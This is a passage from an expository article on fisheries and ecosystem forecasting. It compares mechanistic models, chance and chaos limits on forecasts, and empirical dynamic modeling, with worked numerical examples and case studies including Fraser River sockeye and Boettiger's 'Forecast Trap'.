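| Identify whether two species compete, help each other, or are predator and prey | At least 85% of the versions agreed for fewer than 1% of pairs |

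As a baseline for the first test, the team also forecast that every species would stay at its day-18 number. This forecast did about as well as the fitted models, with a slightly lower median error. Assuming no change is hard to beat over a single day, but a model that cannot beat it does not help with forecasting one day ahead.

The second test is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. The team simulated the interventions but never carried them out in a microcosm, so the 91% measures how often the versions disagreed, not how often they were wrong. Disagreement is still a serious problem for a manager, who could get a different answer from another version that fits the data equally well.

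Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, replied that the test used a poor model. In the Lotka–Volterra equation, a predator's catch rises in direct proportion to the number of prey. Real predators get full, need time to handle each catch, and lose prey that hide. A standard correction for handling time makes the daily catch

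$$
\frac{aN}{1 + ahN}
$$

where *N* is the number of prey, *a* is the share of them the predator would catch in a day if handling took no time, and *h* is the handling time in days. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.1. With 10 prey, the correction barely matters, because the predator eats 0.9 a day instead of 1. With 1,000 prey, it eats 9 a day instead of 100. Without this limit, a model can greatly exaggerate how hard predators hit abundant prey.

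Woodstock and Harris also point out that ecosystem models have passed formal review by independent experts and already support catch advice in the United States. One model helps set limits for Atlantic menhaden, a small fish that larger fish eat. Another estimates how many gag grouper die in red tides (blooms of toxic algae). Approval shows that reviewers found the models useful for particular decisions, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because reviewers can approve a model before anyone knows how its forecasts turned out.

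In *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions—Clarification* (2025), the original team replied that a more nonlinear version of the model, a penalty for overfitting and another measure of fit had not helped either. But they had not tried the feeding limits that Woodstock and Harris describe, and they conceded that their model may have failed to capture how the microcosms worked. They also wrote that they did not and could not claim that all ecosystem models are unreliable.

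An inaccurate model may also be useful. *Informing management decisions for ecological networks* (Adams, Sisson and colleagues, 2020) tested only whether fitted models could predict if removing one species would help or harm another. The models were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the data were generated with the same kind of model that was then fitted, so the test did not show how well the models would predict if their equations were wrong. Botelho and colleagues criticize such tests for that reason.

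The dispute supports a narrower conclusion than either title suggests. A good fit to past data is poor evidence that a model can predict the effects of an intervention, even when the data cover every species. Nobody in this exchange tested a model with realistic feeding against real interventions in the microcosms, which is the experiment that would do most to settle the dispute.

### Why forecasts run out

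Two of the fitted models in the microcosm study had nearly the same parameter values and matched the past equally well, yet their forecasts for two of the three species diverged within three days. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey et al., 2015) calls this kind of limit the forecast horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no longer good enough to use. The horizon depends on the decision as well as the system. The same forecast may be good enough to show whether a stock will grow over the next five years, but good enough to set catch limits for only one year.

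Chaos is one reason the horizon is short. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, even if nothing happens by chance. If the first estimate has an error of *E*₀, the error after time *t* is roughly

$$
E(t) = E_0\,e^{\lambda t}
$$

where *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. The horizon *T* is the time at which the error reaches the largest one a manager can accept:

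$$
T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{E_{\max}}{E_0}
$$

Suppose the first estimate is off by 5%, the error doubles every year, and the manager can accept an error of up to 40%. The forecast is then usable for three years. Better surveys that halved the starting error would extend this by only one year.

Chance also limits how far ahead forecasts are useful. Weather and currents affect how many young fish survive, and nobody can forecast them years ahead. If chance moves a stock up or down by about 20% a year, independently each year, the typical error grows with the square root of time, to about 40% after four years, even with a perfect model and a perfect survey.

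Leaving species out of a model also causes errors. If a model of cod omits capelin, their main food, the effects of a capelin collapse will look like random variation or a change in the cod themselves. But more species do not always make forecasting harder. *Forecasting in the face of ecological complexity* (Daugaard, Munch and colleagues, 2022) found that, in a laboratory community of microbes, species with many weak links to others were easier to forecast than species with a few strong ones.

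Some forecast errors come from processes that nobody thought to include. *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics* (Doak et al., 2008) uses the term "ecological surprises" for the large, unexpected changes in a species' numbers that these processes cause. Most of the experienced field ecologists surveyed for the paper had encountered at least one in their careers. Such a survey cannot give a rate per forecast, and people remember surprises better than uneventful years, but it does suggest that an advisor should expect some surprises.

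In 1988, Barkai and McQuaid reported a reversal of predator and prey off South Africa. Rock lobsters were common around Malgas Island, where they ate whelks, a kind of sea snail. Nearby Marcus Island had dense beds of whelks and almost no lobsters. The researchers moved 1,000 lobsters to Marcus Island. The whelks swarmed over them and ate them, and a week later the researchers could find no live lobsters. In a Lotka–Volterra model, the effect of whelks on lobsters is either always helpful or always harmful, so a model fitted to data from Malgas Island could not have predicted that the whelks would eat the lobsters.

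### When can managers rely on a forecast?

Schindler and Hilborn (2015), in *Prediction, precaution, and policy under global change*, argue that managers should stop waiting for better forecasts. People have observed ecosystems only over short periods and in limited areas, and an ecosystem that looks stable for decades can change abruptly. They expect reliable forecasts to arrive too slowly to guide policy, and ecosystems to change faster than people learn about them. They want researchers to describe a range of plausible futures and look for policies that work acceptably in all of them and respond to what happens.

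Suppose managers expect a stock of 100,000 tonnes and set a catch of 10,000 tonnes. If the stock is only 50,000 tonnes, the fleet takes 20% of it instead of 10%. If managers instead allowed a catch of 10% of whatever a survey found, they would cut the catch to 5,000 tonnes without needing a forecast. Canada did something similar with sockeye in 2009, when it kept the commercial fishery closed after early catches and counts showed that few fish were coming.

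According to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, Hilborn told its advisors that the critical question in the assessment dispute is which harvest rule managers use, not how reliable each assessment is. But the two are hard to separate. Canada's policy of taking a fixed share of the northern cod failed in the 1980s because the estimate of the stock was wrong. A policy that doesn't need a forecast may still need good measurements of present conditions. Choosing policies that work across many futures also requires deciding which futures are plausible, and few people would have included the loss of 10 billion crabs.

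Some forecasts are accurate. Sheldon (2026) reported in *Bristol Bay comes off decade of historic runs* that in July 2026 the sockeye run in Bristol Bay, Alaska, narrowly passed the state's preseason forecast of 44 million fish. One good year is weak evidence, but this forecast has an advantage that many others lack. It covers several rivers, so a bad year in one can offset a good year in another. If nine rivers of equal size had independent errors of 30% each, the error in their total would be about 10%. A manager of a single river would not get that benefit. The forecast of the total also did not predict that the 2026 run would come unusually early.

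Next year's catch is easier to forecast when most of the fish in it are already alive and large enough for surveys to find. Long-lived species are therefore easier to forecast than species whose numbers depend on each year's young. Edgar and colleagues found less bias in assessments with long series of data, and more in regions where the sea was warming quickly. A long record is less useful once conditions move outside the range it covers, as they did for snow crab.

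Forecasts of direct effects are also more reliable than forecasts of indirect ones. In Botelho and colleagues' detailed example, a microcosm with five species, the fitted models' predictions agreed for the species that the simulated intervention directly reduced, but disagreed on almost every effect on the others. A manager can therefore be fairly confident that heavier fishing will leave fewer cod than lighter fishing would, but much less confident about its effect on the shrimp that cod eat.

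## Can a model that learns only from data forecast better than one built on biology?

The models that failed to forecast the microcosms used equations that ecologists had chosen beforehand. Another approach is to forecast from past counts alone. Its best-known form in fisheries is empirical dynamic modeling (EDM), which finds past situations that resemble the present and projects what followed them. In several tests EDM has given better short-term forecasts than mechanistic models, though critics attribute part of that lead to how researchers fitted the mechanistic models. EDM also needs a precedent, which a new intervention may lack.

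### How one species' past carries information about the others

Suppose a survey tracks a small fish, but nobody counts the larger fish that eat it. This year's estimate is 40,000 tonnes. That number alone is a poor guide to next year's stock, which will probably grow if predators are scarce and shrink if they are abundant. The previous estimate helps to distinguish these cases. Predators are probably scarce if it was 20,000 tonnes, because the stock has since doubled, and abundant if it was 60,000.

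In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a much more general version of this idea for systems that follow fixed rules. Under a wide range of conditions, a long enough run of past values of one variable corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, including the unmeasured parts. The theorem does not help if a population changes purely by chance, or if the measured species has no link to the species that matter.

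The length of real records also limits how many past values a forecaster can use. Tsai, Munch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Empirical dynamic modeling for sustainable benchmarks of short-lived species* that the theorem may require twice as many past values as the system has variables, but in practice the data support only about as many as the square root of the number of observations. A system with four variables could therefore need eight past values, and 64 years of annual surveys to support them. Few stocks have such a record, so forecasters usually use fewer values, which makes some different states look alike.

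### A forecast worked by hand

Here is an invented record of the small fish, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 20 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 38 | 20 | 46 | 78 | 58 | 36 | 20 | 42 |

The task is to forecast year 13. If we compare only the latest value, 42, with earlier values, the closest matches are 40, 38 and 46. The values a year later were 70, 20 and 78. The stock grew in two cases and shrank in the other, so the matches don't show clearly whether it will grow or shrink this time.

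EDM instead describes each year by several values. With two, the state in year 12 is (42, 20), meaning 42 this year and 20 last year. Each earlier year from year 2 onward also has a state, which is a point on a graph with this year's stock on one axis and last year's on the other. The distance between two points measures how much the situations differ. For two values per state, the basic method uses the three nearest points, which Edwards, Rogers and Holt (2024), in *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches*, call nearest neighbors:

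| Year | State | Distance from (42, 20) | Stock one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (40, 20) | 2 | 70 |
| 7 | (46, 20) | 4 | 78 |
| 11 | (20, 36) | 27.2 | 42 |

The forecast is a weighted average of the last column, in which closer neighbors count for more:

$$
\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-d_i/d_1}
$$

Here *x* is the stock one year after each neighbor, *d* is that neighbor's distance, and *d*₁ is the distance of the nearest neighbor. The weights are 0.368 for year 2, 0.135 for year 7 and about one millionth for year 11. The forecast is (0.368 × 70 + 0.135 × 78) ÷ 0.503, or about 72,000 tonnes. The years when the stock was near 40 but falling no longer affect the forecast, because including last year's value separates them from the years when the stock was rising.

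To decide how many past values to use, forecasters repeat the calculation for every year whose outcome they know and compare the results. These tests can make the method look more accurate than it would be in real use, because they can draw on data from after the year being forecast. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the method with year-to-year changes in 100 years of simulated salmon numbers, and forecast year 40 from neighbors in years 11, 43 and 98. Using the two later years is fine for explaining the method, but a real forecaster would not have data from them.

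### Did data alone beat the correct equations?

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) set up a test that seemed to favor mechanistic models. They simulated populations with four models, added noise, and fitted each data set with the same equations that had generated it. They compared these forecasts with those of simple methods that used no biological equations. They also used seven series of counts from laboratory populations of flour beetles.

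The simplest of the four models is the logistic map:

$$
N_{t+1} = r\,N_t\left(1 - \frac{N_t}{K}\right)
$$

*N* is the population, *r* is its growth rate and *K* is a limit set by the environment. With *r* at 3.7, the population fluctuates chaotically. Random variation changed the population by about 0.5% at each step, and the simulated observations were typically off by about 20%. The model was fitted to the first 50 steps and tested on the next 50.

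The error measure is the typical size of a forecast's error (the root mean squared error) divided by the standard deviation of the series being forecast. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting the average would score 1.

The beetle model is more elaborate because the beetles eat their own young. It follows larvae (*L*), pupae (*P*) and adults (*A*):

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{t+1} &= b\,A_t\,e^{-c_{el}L_t - c_{ea}A_t}\\
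P_{t+1} &= L_t(1-\mu_l)\\
A_{t+1} &= P_t\,e^{-c_{pa}A_t} + A_t(1-\mu_a)
\end{aligned}
$$

Adults produce new larvae at rate *b*, the *c* terms measure cannibalism, and the *μ* terms are death rates from other causes. *Hybrid modeling and prediction of dynamical systems* (Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores, 2017) describes the experiment behind the data. The experimenters fixed the adult death rate at 0.96, set the passage from pupa to adult at seven levels, and counted each stage every two weeks for 82 weeks.

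A standard Bayesian fitting method often gave parameter values far from the true ones, so even the correct equations forecast poorly. The most accurate short-term forecasts came from a method that, like EDM, rebuilds the system's state from past values. It needed data on only one variable, even when the system had several.

It may seem odd that a standard method would reject the right answer. Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, traced the problem to chaos. A simulation with the correct *r* soon drifts out of step with the data, because nobody knows the starting population exactly. From then on the simulation and the data vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical gap between them is

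$$
\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 1.41\,\sigma
$$

A flat line at the average misses by only *σ*, so over a long series, a wrong model that settles to a steady population can fit better than the right model. In the logistic example, the procedure produced values of *r* that were too low and treated the population's real swings as measurement error.

To fix this, Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 steps into ten pieces of five and estimated a new starting population for each, with the same *r* and *K* for all ten. Errors have little time to grow within five steps. Across 50 simulated data sets, this method gave nearly unbiased estimates of *r* and forecasts only slightly worse than those from the true values. Its short-term forecast errors were also lower than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the data-only methods.

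That is a serious objection to the paper's title, but Hartig and Dormann tested their repair only on the logistic map, though they expected it to work for the other models too. They also compared their errors with published figures instead of running the data-only methods on the same data. Following the original paper's procedure, they started their forecasts from the true population size, which no manager knows.

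Perretti and colleagues replied that a true model is a myth, because the equations ecologists write always differ from the real system. Jabot, in *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, rightly treats this as a separate problem from the unstable fitting. The reply does not support the claim that a model that learns only from data forecasts better than the correct logistic model, because the equations in that test were correct by construction. Hartig and Dormann (2014), in *Consistency of Bayesian and maximum likelihood inference in state-space models*, still maintained that their correction reversed the result.

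The reply is more convincing when applied to real fisheries. Hamilton and colleagues note that even for laboratory beetles, the equations only approximate the life cycle, so the beetle comparison did not include a true model. Hartig and Dormann also grant that the bias may have gone unnoticed in studies of real data, where nobody knows the true parameters. The fitting method can therefore make a mechanistic model forecast badly even when its biology is sound. Finding out whether data-only methods forecast better in a particular fishery requires testing both kinds of model on that fishery's data.

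Jabot also questions whether a user can tell when to distrust a forecast. With a mechanistic model, a scientist can simulate new data from the fitted equations and check whether they resemble the real data. In the logistic example, the bad fit treated the swings as measurement error, so its simulated data might vary as much as the real series. But in the real series, very high values precede low ones. The simulated series would lack this pattern, so checking for it would expose the bad fit. Jabot argued that the reliability of forecasts from nonparametric methods was unknown, and that ecologists should keep to mechanistic models until someone developed a comparable check for them. Later versions of EDM, including the one Tsai and colleagues use, do estimate the uncertainty of each forecast.

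### Does it work on Fraser River sockeye?

Fraser River sockeye are a hard test, as the failed forecast of 2009 showed. A common mechanistic model for salmon is the Ricker model, which forecasts the number of recruits *R* from the number of spawning parents *S*. Scientists can add an environmental variable such as sea temperature, *T*:

$$
R = S\,e^{\,a - bS + cT}
$$

The term −*bS* reduces each parent's success when spawners are crowded. The term *cT* gives temperature the same proportional effect every year. If *c* is −0.2, each extra degree cuts recruitment by 18%, however crowded the spawning grounds are and however much food there is at sea. EDM instead treats temperature as one more value in the state, so its effect can differ from one set of neighbors to another.

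*Equation-free Mechanistic Ecosystem Forecasting using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (Ye, Beamish and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches on the nine historically most abundant Fraser salmon stocks. EDM gave more accurate forecasts, and environmental data improved them significantly. The same kinds of data had not significantly improved forecasts from the extended Ricker models. In *Predicting the Future in a Nonlinear World* (Ye, Deyle and Sugihara, 2015), three of the EDM researchers infer that the environment's effect on these salmon depends on the state of the system.

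They also forecast the 2014 Late Shuswap run in advance. EDM predicted between 4.5 and 9.1 million fish, and the official forecast was 6.9 to 20 million. About 8.8 million returned, according to UC San Diego's *New Technique Improves Forecasts for Canada's Prized Salmon Fishery*. Both ranges contained the result, and the EDM range was about a third as wide. The narrower range is more useful only if it would contain the result as often as the wider one, which one run in one year cannot show.

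*Assessing the impacts of environmental and ecological variables* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that new environmental variables did improve the Ricker model and a similar one for Fraser sockeye, so some of EDM's earlier advantage may have come from which variables the standard models had been given. It also found that models scientists had selected a decade earlier now performed poorly, which suggests that the best forecasting method in one comparison may need to be tested again within ten years.

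The official forecasts remain very uncertain. For 2026, Dionne and Lilly, in *Pre-season run size forecasts for Fraser River sockeye salmon*, gave a median of 7.7 million fish, with an 80% chance that the run would fall between 2 million and 30.6 million. On 28 August, the Pacific Salmon Commission's *2026 Run status of Fraser sockeye and pink salmon* (2026) put the run at 2.8 million. That is within the range, but the top of the range is more than 15 times the bottom, which gives a fishing company little to plan with. All four groups of runs came in at between 21% and 73% of their forecasts, so errors in one group did not offset errors in another.

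A year earlier, the forecast had instead been too low. The commission's *2025 Run status of Fraser sockeye and pink salmon* (2025) gave a forecast of 2.9 million, and Island Fisherman Magazine reports a return of more than 9 million. These errors leave plenty of room for a better method, but they are not evidence that EDM would have done better. When conditions at sea are unusual, EDM may also lack close matches in the past data it uses to forecast.

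### Shrimp, lakes and combined models

Brown shrimp in the Gulf of Mexico suit EDM better than most fished species. They live for about a year, so they die before scientists can finish a conventional assessment. A 2019 review also found technical faults in the US government's assessment models for Gulf shrimp, including conflicts between abundance indices.

Tsai and colleagues forecast the shrimp survey index from about three decades of surveys and catches. Their model has the form

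$$
x_t = f\left(x_{t-1} - q\,c_{t-1},\ \ldots,\ x_{t-m} - q\,c_{t-m}\right)
$$

where *x* is the survey index, *c* is the catch, and *q* converts catch into the same units as the index. Each bracketed term is an estimate of the shrimp that survived the season's fishing. The data determine the shape of *f*. With only one past year, this is close to a traditional fisheries model in which next year's stock depends on this year's survivors.

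An *R*² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than predicting the average. The shrimp forecasts scored 0.1 using one past year and 0.71 using four. On the error scale used for the beetle and logistic tests, that is a drop from about 0.95 to 0.54. Based on Takens's theorem, we would expect this improvement if unmeasured species and conditions affect the shrimp. Adding rainfall and other environmental data improved the forecasts only slightly, perhaps because the past survey values already contained much of the same information.

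The score of 0.71 is probably too high. The team forecast each year from the other years, including later ones, and used the same scores to pick the best of at least a dozen versions. Scoring the model on years that weren't used to choose it would be more convincing. A model that forecasts well can also still give bad advice, since two versions with nearly equal scores gave estimates of the largest sustainable catch that differed by a factor of six.

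Simple forecasting methods belong in such comparisons too. Petchey and colleagues cite a study in which the most accurate forecast for some wild animal populations was the latest count. That method would probably have done badly for brown shrimp, because the one-year version of the model, which could have reproduced it, scored only 0.1.

Researchers can combine mechanistic equations with forecasts learned from data. Hamilton and colleagues replaced some of the equations in a mechanistic model with nonparametric forecasts. This hybrid improved short-term forecasts when the model's parameters were very uncertain. For the beetles, a modeler might keep the equation for how larvae become pupae but estimate the more complicated effects of cannibalism from data. Edwards and colleagues mention a similar combination for Lake Geneva, where researchers used a physical model of the lake's water and EDM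 for its biology and chemistry.

*Integrating biological and machine learning models for rainbow trout growth* (2026) compared several ways of predicting how fast trout grow in the Lower Colorado River. Ensembles, which combined the outputs of several models, were the most accurate. But ordinary growth equations stayed competitive once they included environmental data, and the best models had 70 to 80% less error than baseline models without such data. The choice of inputs may have mattered as much as the choice between biology and machine learning. Growth is also easier to predict than the number of trout.

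### What happens when the present has no precedent?

In all these tests, the years being forecast came from much the same system as the years in the record. A manager who tries something new may change the system. Suppose in year 12 of the invented record, managers remove most of the predators for the first time. The state is still (42, 20), the nearest neighbor is still only 2 away, and the forecast is still 72,000 tonnes. But many more small fish now survive, and the next survey finds 120,000 tonnes.

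Last year's stock was useful because it carried information about predators, and the intervention broke that link. A forecaster looking at the calculation would still see two close matches that agreed with each other, and so would have no warning of the failure.

A year later the state is (120, 42), well outside the earlier record, in which the stock never exceeded 78. The three nearest neighbors are now years 8, 3 and 4, at distances of 42, 50 and 66. The stock in the year after each was 58, 60 and 38, so the forecast for year 14 is about 54,000 tonnes, less than half the current stock. The forecast is this low because predators always ended a boom in the past, but those predators are now gone. The stock might stay near 120,000 tonnes, or it might run out of food and crash to 10,000, and nothing in the record favors either outcome.

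The forecast also barely depends on the size of the stock now. If the survey had found 200,000 tonnes instead of 120,000, the same three neighbors would give a forecast of 53,000. A weighted average of past outcomes cannot exceed the highest of them. Some versions of EDM fit a line through the neighbors and can forecast beyond past values, but those forecasts are still guesses when the neighbors are distant.

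This time the distance to the nearest neighbor is a warning, because it is 42 instead of 2. A program could report that distance beside every forecast. The model that Tsai and colleagues use does something similar. Far from its data, its forecast returns toward the historical average and its stated uncertainty widens to about the full range of past variation. This is better than false confidence, but that range may still be too narrow for an unprecedented intervention. The stated uncertainty would also have been small in year 12, because the state looked familiar.

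A stock's fishing history also affects what a model can learn about future catches. Tsai and colleagues simulated stocks under two histories, one in which the harvest rate only rose and one in which it rose and fell. From 32-year records, EDM's estimates of the largest sustainable catch were correct on average under both, but much less precise when the rate had only risen. In that history, heavy fishing occurs only in the later years, and the record contains no example of how the stock responds when fishing eases.

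A mechanistic model can be used to predict what would happen in situations without precedent. If its equations include a predator, a scientist can set the number of predators to zero and calculate what follows. Petchey and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer models of processes, other things being equal, though they call it a suggested advantage. The calculation is only as good as the equations are under conditions that nobody has observed. Ye, Deyle and Sugihara point out that simple fitted equations also lose their predictive power when a system enters a new state and its relationships change. EDM fitted to the neighboring island's record would at least have found no close matches for the situation of the lobsters moved to Marcus Island, a warning that a fitted equation does not give.

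An advisor whose workings nobody understands can still make good forecasts, but only in a limited range of conditions. A manager can check its record against simple forecasting methods on years it was not trained on, without following its calculations. A good record is a reason to trust the advisor in conditions like those of the test, but much less reason to trust it when it recommends something the fishery has never tried.

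EDM can show which past years a forecast is based on, which makes it less opaque than many data-only methods. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* (2023) presents it as a method whose forecasts people can inspect. In the worked example, a manager can see that the 72,000 tonnes came from years 2 and 7 and ask whether anything important has changed since. Someone who knew about the predator removal would discount the forecast immediately, although the program had no information about it. A neural network trained on the same record would not ordinarily list the years behind its answer. For some decisions, the record contains no comparable years. When Canada closed the northern cod fishery, for example, no survey had ever recorded how the stock responded to a moratorium.

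## Does the model with the best forecasts give the best advice?

The model with the best forecasts does not always give the best advice. The tests of EDM and mechanistic models judged each method by its forecasts, and a manager choosing an advisor would probably do the same. But the manager has to decide how much to catch, and *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses simulated fisheries to show that the model with more accurate forecasts can lead to a much worse decision. In such cases, the stock and the catch stay low, and because the forecasts come true, the manager concludes that the fishery can do no better.

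### What counts as a good forecast?

The comparison needs a fair way to score forecasts. A forecast of a fish stock should give a range as well as a number, so the score has to reward accuracy without rewarding false confidence. A score is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probabilities they really believe, and strictly proper if anything else does worse on average. For a forecast with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a common strictly proper score is

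$$
S = -\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 2\ln\sigma
$$

where *x* is the stock that the survey later finds. Higher scores are better. The first term penalizes misses that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, and the second penalizes vagueness.

Suppose next year's stock will average 50,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of 5,000. If stock is measured in thousands of tonnes, a forecaster who gives those figures scores −4.2 on average. A forecaster who gives the right mean but the wrong standard deviation scores −7.6 if it is 2,000 and −6.1 if it is 20,000. No forecaster can expect to beat the true model on such a score. Boettiger also scored each forecast only against later observations, so the results do not come from overfitting, in which a model matches the noise in old data.

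### Accurate forecasts of a declining fishery

The first simulated system has five species: three competing kinds of river herring, and the striped bass and cormorants that eat them. The manager counts only the bass and the cormorants. Utility is a single measure of how well the fishery meets the manager's goals. Half of it comes from conserving cormorants, and a quarter each from catches of bass and herring. At the start, the manager chooses how hard to fish the herring and the bass, and cannot change either choice later.

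The two available models both treat the three kinds of herring as one. Model A has the right feeding relationships, but its values for herring growth are less accurate than its other values because nobody counts herring. Model B leaves out the feeding link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring. Both models are consistent with the limited historical data.

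Model A forecast both bass and cormorants accurately, well into the future. It correctly predicted steady declines under the policy that looked best, but that policy achieved 38% of the attainable utility. Model B's forecasts were too optimistic for bass and too pessimistic for cormorants, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted range, yet its policy achieved nearly the maximum utility.

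The manager had only two numbers to choose, so a model could get much of the biology wrong and still lead to nearly the right pair. Boettiger does not trace exactly how model B did this, but turns to a simpler fishery where the reason is easier to see.

### A manager who learned the wrong lesson

The second fishery has one species. Each year the manager measures the stock and then sets the total allowable catch (TAC). The submitted draft of the paper, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations. If the fleet leaves a stock of *S*, the candidate models forecast next year's stock as

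$$
f(S) = S + rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)
$$

where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the size of the unfished stock. Model 1 has *r* = 2 and *K* = 16, and model 2 has *r* = 0.5 and *K* = 10. The true system, which the manager never sees, follows a different equation:

$$
f(S) = S + 0.002\,S^4\left(1-\frac{S}{10}\right)
$$

Random variation then moves the stock up or down by about 5% a year. Leaving that aside, the equations give these results, in arbitrary units:

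| | Next year's stock if the fleet leaves 5 | Next year's stock if the fleet leaves 8 | Stock size at which growth peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 5 |
| True system | 5.6 | 9.6 | 8 |

Boettiger calculated the best policy for each model with an algorithm that considers every possible sequence of future decisions, so poor results come from the model rather than from poor use of its forecasts. In 100 simulations of 100 years each, model 2 forecast far better than model 1, with and without fishing. But model 1's policy produced both a larger fish stock and more income.

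Perhaps a manager who kept an open mind would do better. Boettiger tested this with adaptive management, in which each year's outcome also tests ideas about how the system works. The manager began 99% sure of model 1, the one with the better policy, and updated that belief after each survey by Bayes' rule:

$$
\frac{P(M_2 \mid x)}{P(M_1 \mid x)} = \frac{P(M_2)}{P(M_1)} \times \frac{p(x \mid M_2)}{p(x \mid M_1)}
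$$

The last fraction compares how probable the survey result *x* was under each model. If the fleet leaves 8, the next survey result is about 9.6, which is close to model 2's forecast of 8.8 and far from model 1's forecast of 16. With the draft's noise levels, that one survey turns odds of 99 to 1 in favor of model 1 into odds of more than a billion billion to 1 against it. The manager switches to model 2 and starts overfishing. Boettiger repeated the test with 42 models covering a wide range of *r* and *K*, and the manager again abandoned model 1 quickly.

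The value of information is the expected utility with the information minus the expected utility without it. Boettiger reports values of −58% with two models and −32% with 42 models. These percentages make sense as losses compared with using model 1 alone, which would mean the learning manager earned about 42% as much with two models and 68% as much with 42 models. The draft's equations give a similar figure for two models, because a stock held at 5 yields about 0.6 a year and a stock held at 8 yields about 1.6. The paper's wording could suggest that the manager's total income was negative, but income cannot fall below zero because fishing costs nothing in these equations.

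Managers who use free information well never expect, under their own beliefs, to be worse off for having it. The value here is negative because Boettiger measured the results in the true system, to which the manager's beliefs assigned zero probability.

### Why a bad forecaster can give good advice

In 1979 William Reed worked out the best policy for a fishery like this one. When random variation is small, the fleet should catch everything above a fixed stock size *S* each year, and nothing if the stock is below it. The best *S* satisfies

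$$
f'(S) = \frac{1}{\delta}
$$

Here *δ* is the value today of a fish caught next year, if a fish caught today is worth 1. The slope *f*′(*S*) is the number of extra fish next year from leaving one more fish in the water now. Leaving that fish reduces today's catch by one fish and adds *f*′(*S*) fish next year, which are worth *δf*′(*S*) today. The manager should leave more fish until that value falls to 1. Boettiger's paper gives the condition as *f*(*x*) = *x*/*δ*, but with *δ* = 1 that would give the size of the unfished stock. The version with the slope matches the policies the paper reports.

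Take the candidate models' equation with *K* = 100 and *δ* = 1. The condition becomes

$$
1 + r\left(1-\frac{2S}{100}\right) = 1
$$

The solution is *S* = 50, whatever *r* is. From a stock of 50, a model with *r* = 0.4 forecasts 60 for next year and a model with *r* = 0.8 forecasts 70. At least one forecast must be badly wrong, yet the best policy under both models is to leave 50. If future catches count for less than present ones, the two policies differ slightly. With *δ* = 0.95, the best policy is to leave 43 under the first model and 47 under the second.

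A forecast depends on the height of the growth curve, while the best policy depends on its slope. Model 2 forecasts well because its curve stays close to the true one, but its growth peaks in the wrong place. Model 1's growth peaks in the right place, even though its curve is far too high.

This also explains why 42 models did not solve the problem. In every model of this form, growth peaks at half the size of the unfished stock, but in the true system it peaks at four-fifths. A candidate that matches the true unfished stock of 10 has peak growth at 5, while one that matches the true peak at 8 has an unfished stock of 16. No values of *r* and *K* match both, so more candidates of the same form could not supply a model with good forecasts and the best policy.

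Model 1's advice is good only if the manager measures the stock before setting the catch. With a measured stock of 9.6 and a target of 8, the manager allows a catch of 1.6, and the model's forecast of 16 doesn't affect the decision. If the manager had instead set the catch in advance from that forecast, the allowed catch would have been 8, and the fleet would have left a stock of only 1.6, which barely grows. Where surveys take place long before the season, managers need a forecast of the stock itself, so errors in the predicted stock size affect the catch they allow.

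*Incorporating Climate Variation into Salmon Forecasts* supports the broader point that the value of a forecast depends on the harvest strategy. It describes simulations of coho salmon on the Oregon coast, for which the researchers had developed a much better forecast from climate data. The quality of the forecast affected the results under a traditional strategy but made little difference under a precautionary one.

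### Would the manager notice?

According to Boettiger, a manager who followed model 2 would see little sign that anything was wrong, because stock sizes and catches would match its predictions. The manager would conclude that the fishery was naturally unproductive, when the real cause was overfishing. A manager who followed model 1 would get the best possible catch, even though the model's forecasts failed badly every year.

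The draft's equations suggest that model 2's predictions match less closely than this. If the fleet leaves 5, model 2 forecasts a stock of about 6.3, with a 95% range of roughly 5.4 to 7.2. The true average is 5.6. Nearly all surveys would fall below the central forecast, and the catch would average half of what model 2 predicted. A manager who checked only whether surveys fell inside the range might still be satisfied, because most of them would. Errors that always go in the same direction are a warning sign, and they should have been taken as one in the case of northern cod.

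Correcting that error would not change the advice. If *r* is lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the model forecasts 5.6 from a stock of 5, which is right on average, but its growth still peaks at 5. Years of data from a stock held near one size can show how much it grows at that size, but very little about how growth changes with stock size. In the true system, leaving one more fish in the water at a stock of 5 would add almost 1.4 fish to the next year's stock. The manager would expect it to add only one, and forecasts that are right on average would not reveal the mistake.

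The manager's growing confidence is therefore weak evidence of a good policy. *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* describes how hard it generally is to tell information that reduces uncertainty from information that only makes people feel more confident.

Northern cod show why a real case would be hard to diagnose. The limit for the critical zone has fallen repeatedly as estimates of the stock's productivity have changed. The stock may have become less productive since the capelin collapse, or it may only look unproductive because it is small, and would grow faster if it were larger. Unlike the simulated manager's record, the cod record includes years when the stock was much larger, but conditions in the sea have changed since then.

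### When a model fits the data it causes

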